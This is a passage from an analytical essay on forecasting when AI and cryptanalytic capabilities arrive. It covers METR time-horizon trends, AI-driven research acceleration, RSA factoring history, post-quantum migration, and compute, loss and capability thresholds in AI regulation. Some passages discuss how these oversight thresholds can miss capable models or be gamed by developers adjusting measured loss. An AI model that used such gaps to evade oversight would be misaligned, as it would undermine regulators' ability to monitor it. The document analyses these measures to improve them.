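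The next leading model, Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. In May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new set METR published in November, which has much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker on judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

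### When the two forecasts disagree

To compare a performance trend with a cost-based forecast, the forecaster has to express the goal in the trend's units. If the goal is software tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours, a model with a 12-hour time horizon needs that horizon to double 3.8 times. Those doublings take 11 months at the fastest of METR's three rates and two years at the slowest. If a cost-based forecast puts the same goal 12 years away, even after including a switch rate, then R is probably too high.

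But the goal may also be harder than the tasks in the trend. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs depend on other people and on knowledge of earlier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google released on their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. If task length grows 3.6× a year, closing a 33-fold gap would take almost three years. At 17× a year, it would take a little over one. Naam also found that the gap was widening, which would make the delay longer.

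A forecaster can use the trend for goals that resemble METR's tasks, and add a few years for work inside a company. A goal such as running a whole company has no measured trend, so the forecaster has to rely on the cost-based forecast without this check.

### Testing the procedure on past forecasts

The fifth step is to make the forecast again using only the information available at some earlier date, then compare it with what happened. This gives a rough check of the switch rate. At 4.8 percent a year and a three-year delay, a new method has a 29 percent chance of reaching a goal within ten years and a 56 percent chance within twenty. Across the five cases, the expected number of successes is about 1.4 in the first ten years and 2.8 in the first twenty. There were actually one (Go) and three (Go, speech and protein shapes). The timing is about right, but the rate came from the same five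 cases, so a large mismatch was unlikely. A proper test would take the rate from one group of technologies and apply it to another.

METR's trend allows a stricter test. In early 2025, the best model could complete one-hour tasks. If task length had doubled every seven months, it would have reached 3.3 hours a year later, but Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Doubling every four months would have given eight hours. The 2025 paper had mentioned that progress might have accelerated since 2024, and a forecaster who gave that possibility some weight would have come closer to the result.

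Cotra, who now works at METR, made the same mistake in January 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she describes how she raised the long-run trend slightly to forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be under 40 hours. By March, Opus 4.6 was already halfway to 24 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative. Extending an envelope curve works when a new method continues progress at the old pace, but not when the pace changes.

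Forecasts for 2025 from a larger group had a better record. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people, many of them early in their careers in AI, to predict results for the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their answers with the outcomes:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research problems in machine learning (human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
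| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

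Respondents could give ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the outcome. On the five technical tests, about 81 percent of the ranges contained it, so people were about as uncertain as they should have been. They did much worse on revenue. The starting figure was a few months out of date, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents extrapolated two- to threefold annual growth, while revenue grew 4.8-fold.

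The mathematics forecasts show how people react to a new method. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open, and the best score on FrontierMath jumped from 2 percent to about 24 percent. People who answered before the announcement hadn't allowed enough for an advance of this size, and their median forecast was around 30 percent too low. Those who answered afterwards slightly overreacted, with a median forecast around 10 percent too high.

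A forecaster's accuracy over twelve months is weak evidence about whether to trust their forecasts of ten years or more. The respondents who expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030 predicted the year's technical results about as well as those who expected it later.

### Is the switch rate rising?

The estimate of 4.8 percent a year comes from decades when people did all the research. If AI systems now do a growing share of it, new methods may arrive faster.

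The most detailed evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR's staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. In the main measurement, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

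METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

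Data on everyday work inside other companies suggests less progress. According to Naam, the length of tasks AI could complete in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted, and Google's internal figure was also far below the extrapolations. These figures and METR's estimate could both be accurate, because the figures describe what AI can do inside a company, while METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

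Anthropic's models may also have started improving faster simply because the company got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in November 2026 that OpenAI's models had begun to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. If Anthropic's acceleration came from the same change of method reaching a second company, it is no evidence that AI is producing new methods faster. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80 percent refers to the period since then, for which much of the evidence is secret.

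The same problem arises with data from OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the error of OpenAI's models in predicting text had fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as in the previous three years. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offered a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of research and unused computing power took effect together. A catch-up after a delay looks like acceleration if the measurement begins when the delay ends.

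Even if AI is speeding up research, it may not be speeding up the part that affects the switch rate. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and most of what AI does well is of this kind, such as writing code, running experiments and tuning designs. Speeding up this work should mainly raise h, the yearly gain from better methods. Inventing a new method also takes judgement, both to choose a research direction and to recognise a promising result, and METR found the models weaker at this. But running many more experiments gives researchers more chances to find something new by accident.

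Some forecasters nevertheless made large changes. Before METR's assessment, none of the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave more than an even chance that AI systems would do research better than the best human teams before 2029. Afterwards, all of them expected such systems in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also moved his dates earlier but was less sure that the acceleration would lead to further acceleration. The speed-up at Anthropic counts against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would quickly cancel out the benefit of extra research labour, but the shortage could still slow progress later. Some new methods also outperform older ones only at larger scales, so researchers may not find them until they have more computing power.

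If METR's full twofold speed-up applied to new methods, the switch rate in the example would rise from 5 to 10 percent a year, and the chance of success within 10 years would rise from 37 to 55 percent. With the 1.4-fold figure for all developers, the chance would rise to 45 percent. If AI also shortened the time a method takes to mature from three years to one, the chance in the twofold case would reach 63 percent. For now, it is better to use these speed-ups in separate scenarios than to replace the historical rate, because nobody has yet measured how often AI-assisted research produces a change of method.

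## Judging dates for dangerous capabilities

The Deep Thought team's forecast of when a computer would become chess champion was five years too early, but the error mattered little. A five-year error matters much more when the forecast is for a capability that people could use to cause serious harm, because somebody has to build a safeguard before it arrives. A date that is too early leads people to spend money sooner than they needed to, while one that is too late may leave them without protection for several years.

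With encryption, the harm can begin before the capability arrives. In a December 2026 advisory, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they could (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 20 years and needs five years to replace its encryption. The last records it encrypts with the old system must stay secret until 25 years from now, so an attack that becomes possible in 24 years is already a problem.

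### A safeguard that takes seven years

The invented forecast from the previous section can show how a switch rate affects such a decision. With the current method alone, the chance of reaching the goal is 10 percent after 10 years and 50 percent after 20. Suppose the goal is a dangerous capability, a safeguard takes seven years to build, and a government wants the safeguard ready before the chance of the capability reaches 10 percent.

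| Switch rate per year | Years until the chance reaches 10% | Latest time to start the safeguard | Chance that the capability arrives before a safeguard started today is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | In 3 years | 3% |
| 1.3% | 7.7 | In about 8 months | 8% |
| 5% | 4.9 | 2 years ago | 21% |
| 12.3% | 3.8 | 3 years ago | 41% |

A 5 percent switch rate shortens the wait until the median date by a little over a third, but it halves the wait until the 10 percent date. The current method has almost no chance of succeeding in the first five years, so nearly all the early risk comes from new methods. A planner who looks only at the median will miss most of this effect.

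The government could still decide to wait three years. Without a switch rate, waiting raises the chance of being late from 3 to 10 percent, so starting now is worthwhile if being late would do more than about 14 times as much damage as the extra cost of starting now. With a switch rate of 5 percent, waiting raises the chance from 21 to 37 percent, and the damage would only have to be more than about six times the extra cost. For a safeguard against a major attack, the damage would easily exceed both thresholds.

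The 10 percent date depends heavily on the assumption that a new method needs three years to mature. If similar methods are already maturing, the delay drops out of the formula and the date is only about two years away. Nobody can estimate a switch rate precisely enough to choose between two years and eight, so it may be more useful to shorten the time the safeguard needs, for example by designing and testing it before anyone decides to install it.

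### Factoring a 129-digit number

Cryptographers make this kind of judgement whenever they choose a cipher, because they need to know how much computing a future attacker would need to break it. One of their most famous estimates concerned RSA, an encryption system introduced in 1977. Each RSA user publishes a large number, the product of two secret primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is much harder, and anyone who could do it could read the user's messages.

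In August 1977, RSA's inventors published a 129-digit number and an encrypted message in *Scientific American* and offered $100 to the first person to decode the message. One of them, Ronald Rivest, had estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take at least 40 quadrillion years with the best method known. He assumed a computer that could do a billion multiplications of such numbers every second, which was far faster than any that existed.

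Atkins, Graff and colleagues decoded the message in 1994 and used it as the title of their paper, *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*. Rivest no longer remembered how he had reached his estimate of the decoding time, so they tried to reconstruct it. The fastest method with a published analysis in 1977 would have needed at most 4 quadrillion years, and they suspected that he had miscounted the zeros.

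About 600 volunteers lent the team more than 1,600 machines, which worked for just under 220 days. The team used the quadratic sieve, a method researchers had developed since 1977. It looks for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the target. For example, 10 and 3 work for 91, because 10² = 100 and 3² = 9 both leave a remainder of 9. Their difference is 7, their sum is 13, and 7 × 13 = 91. Nobody can find such a pair directly for a 129-digit number, so the program collected more than 8 million partial results and combined them.

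Atkins and colleagues imagined running another newer method on Rivest's hypothetical computer, to separate the effect of better methods from that of faster machines. That method would have had a fair chance of factoring the 129-digit number in two months, about 240 quadrillion times faster than Rivest's estimate. If he did miscount the zeros, it would still have been about 24 quadrillion times faster.

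Forecasts for a single method were much more accurate. The usual unit was the mips-year, the work a computer does in a year at a million instructions a second. Factoring a 116-digit number with the quadratic sieve had taken about 400 mips-years. From that, researchers predicted 950 for a 120-digit number, and the actual figure was 825. Extending the curve to 129 digits gave 4,200, and the volunteers used roughly 4,000 to 6,000.

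Atkins and colleagues then estimated that the same program would need at least 500,000 mips-years to factor a 512-bit number, which has about 155 digits and was a common size for RSA keys. They warned that a newer method, the number field sieve, might do better, and thought it wiser not to make a firm prediction. In August 1999 another team factored a 512-bit number with the number field sieve, using less than 10,000 mips-years. The estimate may well have been right for the quadratic sieve, but within about five years it was at least 50 times too high as a guide to the safety of a 512-bit key.

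An envelope curve would have helped. Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that the largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year. At that rate, the record would have gone from 129 digits in April 1994 to 155 around the end of 1998, about eight months before it actually did. This is only a rough check, since Grace's data for estimating the rate included both records.

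### Key sizes that allow for better attacks

In 2001 Arjen Lenstra, who had helped to factor the 129-digit number, and Eric Verheul published a rule for choosing keys that would stay safe for 20 or 30 years. Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, started from DES, an older US standard cipher. They assumed that DES gave businesses adequate protection in 1982, when breaking it would have taken about half a million mips-years. They then increased the required effort each year to keep up with attackers:

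| What improves | Lenstra and Verheul's assumption | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | Doubles every 18 months | 1.59× |
| Attackers' budgets | Double every 10 years | 1.07× |
| Methods of attacking RSA | Halve the work every 18 months | 1.59× |

The growth rates in the first two rows together make attackers about 200 times stronger each decade, and the third row multiplies that by another 100. Lenstra and Verheul based the third row on the previous 25 years, in which better methods had helped attackers about as much as faster hardware. They listed 15 advances since the early 1970s and saw no reason to expect the advances to stop. Their estimate therefore includes both g and h from the date formula.

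Lenstra and Verheul's formula for the number field sieve gives about 1,880 bits for a key that had to be safe in 2020, and about 1,380 without the allowance for better methods. The extra 500 bits protect against a 16,000-fold improvement in methods between 1999 and 2020, and require only some extra computing from the user. By early 2020 the largest RSA number publicly factored had 829 bits, so the longer key still had a wide margin. Lenstra and Verheul intended this, because they preferred keys that were somewhat too long to keys that were too short.

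They also did not assume that published attacks were the best in existence. In 1993 Michael Wiener presented a design for a $1 million machine that could break DES in three and a half hours. Someone then offered him a similar machine, already five years old, for 85 percent of the price.

A steady rate can't describe every kind of progress, though. General attacks on elliptic-curve systems, a rival to RSA with shorter keys, had barely improved since 1978, so Lenstra and Verheul assumed by default that they wouldn't improve at all. They gave a second set of key sizes for readers who expected these attacks to improve as fast as those on RSA, but feared that any real advance might be fatal to elliptic-curve systems. In the 1980s a new kind of attack had suddenly destroyed a popular family of ciphers known as knapsack systems, and they warned that a "single bright idea" could do the same again.

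Their rule therefore allows for gradual improvement but has no rate for switches to a new method. Adding one would have helped little in choosing a key size, because after a large enough advance no practical key would be long enough and the whole system would have to be replaced.

### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave part of the reason in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

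According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and are not an immediate threat to the public. They don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't work out how much computing an attack would take or how sudden the advance was. The statement doesn't name the affected systems. Tsai reports that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

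Organisations planned the move to post-quantum systems around the date when somebody might build a large enough quantum computer. A forecast of that date doesn't account for mathematical discoveries made with AI. The new systems should protect against both threats. This was partly luck, but it shows the value of a safeguard that doesn't depend on which method an attacker uses.

Anthropic and OpenAI also moved up the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, starting with the most critical. They could do this because the replacement standards already existed. If cryptographers had waited for evidence of a working attack before designing them, the companies would have had nothing to switch to.

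Newer cryptographic systems can fail too. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported that researchers using one of Anthropic's models had significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to resist quantum computers. No working product was affected. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding attacks, because engineers were still choosing and testing quantum-resistant replacements. An organisation that had rushed to adopt HAWK would now have to switch again. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that readiness now depends more on being able to change algorithms quickly than on trusting any one of them.

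### Thresholds that count training compute

A similar problem arises in AI laws that use how much compute today's method needs to decide which models need special attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

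In December 2026 Jared Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that some of them had advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports the figure. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that many had used far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Some of the strongest models in the world were therefore below California's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. A company that has trained one model above it still has the law's general duties, but it doesn't have to publish a report on a new model below the threshold.

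A fixed threshold also corresponds to greater capability as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need only 10²⁵ in about two years, or in about 15 months if it falls sixfold a year. To keep covering models with the same dangerous capability, legislators would have to lower the threshold every year. But if they mainly want to cover the few leading developers, they may have to raise it as training budgets grow, so a single threshold can't serve both aims for long.

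There is still a good case for thresholds based on computing. Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use, but nobody can test the model yet. Computing is also fairly easy to measure and hard to hide, and a threshold spares thousands of small developers from paying for safety tests. Capability tests have problems too. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

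These advantages are strongest if the threshold only decides which models to examine first. The EU's rule partly works this way, because a developer can argue that its model is not dangerous enough to qualify, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Treating the threshold as a sign of safety is riskier, because a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be dangerous even though it is below California's threshold.

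### Limits on loss and on research computing

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text, instead. Companies would agree on limits based partly on loss, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought this was much better than measuring computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from using computing power more efficiently. Loss reflects those efficiency gains, at least in pretraining.

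It misses gains from reinforcement learning, however. Kaplan's reply included several examples, which the Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. The scores are from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

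GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, so a limit based on loss would have stopped it first, although o1 and o3 were more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan also warned that developers could change their measured loss by adjusting how they train or test a model. A limit might even encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thought could be more dangerous. Like a compute threshold, a limit on loss works best for the method in use when the limit was set.

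Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of a company's computing that goes to research on more capable AI. In their example, this share falls from 64 to 19 percent, and an independent auditor checks the figures. Their rough estimate is that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. The cap limits the search for new methods as well as the use of current ones, so it should lower the switch rate, though it can't stop a discovery that needs little computing.

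### Thresholds based on capability

Many developers' safety rules refer directly to what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, gives the example of a model helping people with only basic technical training to create and use weapons of mass destruction. The developer chooses such capabilities in advance, tests each new model for them, and adds safeguards if it finds them. These rules apply whether the capability came from a larger training run or from a new method.

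A test that detects a dangerous capability only once a model has it comes too late for any safeguard that takes years to put in place. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would have its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company planned to release the rest of the model broadly soon. OpenAI could limit access to its own model quickly, but hospitals and water companies can't replace old computer systems that fast. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, more than 100 companies had warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

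A threshold can instead refer to expected capability, which gives more time to prepare. Anthropic's safety policy has such a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and it applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It had not observed a large enough speed-up from its current models.

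Outsiders can't easily check a company's forecast. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. A company that wanted to avoid extra safeguards could forecast slower progress. If it had to publish its forecasts and how they turned out, as weather services do, others could at least see whether its predicted dates were usually too late.

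### What experts expected

Experts have predicted too late a date for at least one dangerous capability. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Most expected this only after 2030. When the institute and its partners ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had probably already reached that level.

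The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists. The experts estimated that strong safeguards, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA, would bring it back to about 0.4 percent. Someone who accepted the 1.5 percent estimate and the forecast that AI would match the virologists only after 2030 would have thought there were at least five years to put these safeguards in place.

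The test doesn't show that o3 could help someone cause an epidemic. Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, and the estimates of risk are judgements that nobody can check against a record. The error in the date is clearer, though it differs slightly from the errors in the historical cases because the experts were partly wrong about what existing models could already do. Testing the best available models before asking for forecasts would have removed much of the error.

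In the AI Digest survey, people likewise underestimated progress on security competitions, though their forecasts were better for most of the other technical tests. These two examples are a reason to give early dates more weight when a safeguard takes years to put in place, but they can't show that forecasts of dangerous capabilities are usually late.

### Signs that a date is failing

A forecaster can watch for evidence that the cost curve no longer describes how people are making progress:

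- Developers get the expected performance with much less of the resource that the forecast counts. The Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP are an example.
- Capability rises while the forecast's own measure hardly moves, as with the three Sonnet models.
- A rival method is still worse but improves faster with scale, as neural translation once did.
- Several independent measures of progress speed up together. In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models.
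- People with private information bring forward their own expensive plans, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their encryption.

The rival method's steeper slope usually gives the earliest warning, because it can show up in small experiments. A general acceleration becomes visible only after the new method is in use. The companies' change of plan is good evidence because replacing encryption is expensive, whereas a public warning costs little and may help sell security products.

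Any of these signs can also appear when nothing important has changed. Suppose a sign appears in 80 percent of the years in which a new method arrives and in 10 percent of other years. If new methods arrive in 5 percent of years, 1,000 years would bring 50 new methods, 40 correct warnings and 95 false alarms, so about 30 percent of the warnings would be right. Waiting for two independent signs, each this reliable, would raise that to 77 percent but would miss more than a third of the new methods.

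A single result can be misleading. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend on Anthropic's capabilities index, a gap equal to about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above the same trend. A forecaster who had redrawn the trend to fit Mythos Preview would have predicted too high a score for Opus 4.7. But Opus 4.7 was the less capable of the two models, so its score didn't show that the first result was a fluke.

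If a government imposed Larsen and Dean's cap because of a false alarm, it would delay useful research in medicine and other fields as well as dangerous work. After a false alarm, people may also ignore the next warning. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept some delay to useful research when they say which projects such a cap should cover. They would rather count a harmless project as capability research than miss one that speeds up AI. They don't count everything a company does, partly because they think the company should be able to use its remaining computing power to improve safety.

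A 30 percent chance that a warning is right is more than enough to justify preparations that take little time or money, but it may be too low for measures that are expensive or hard to reverse. A hospital could begin by listing the ciphers each of its systems uses and trying out a replacement on one system. If the warning proved wrong, the hospital would have lost some staff time, but its next change of encryption would take less than five years.
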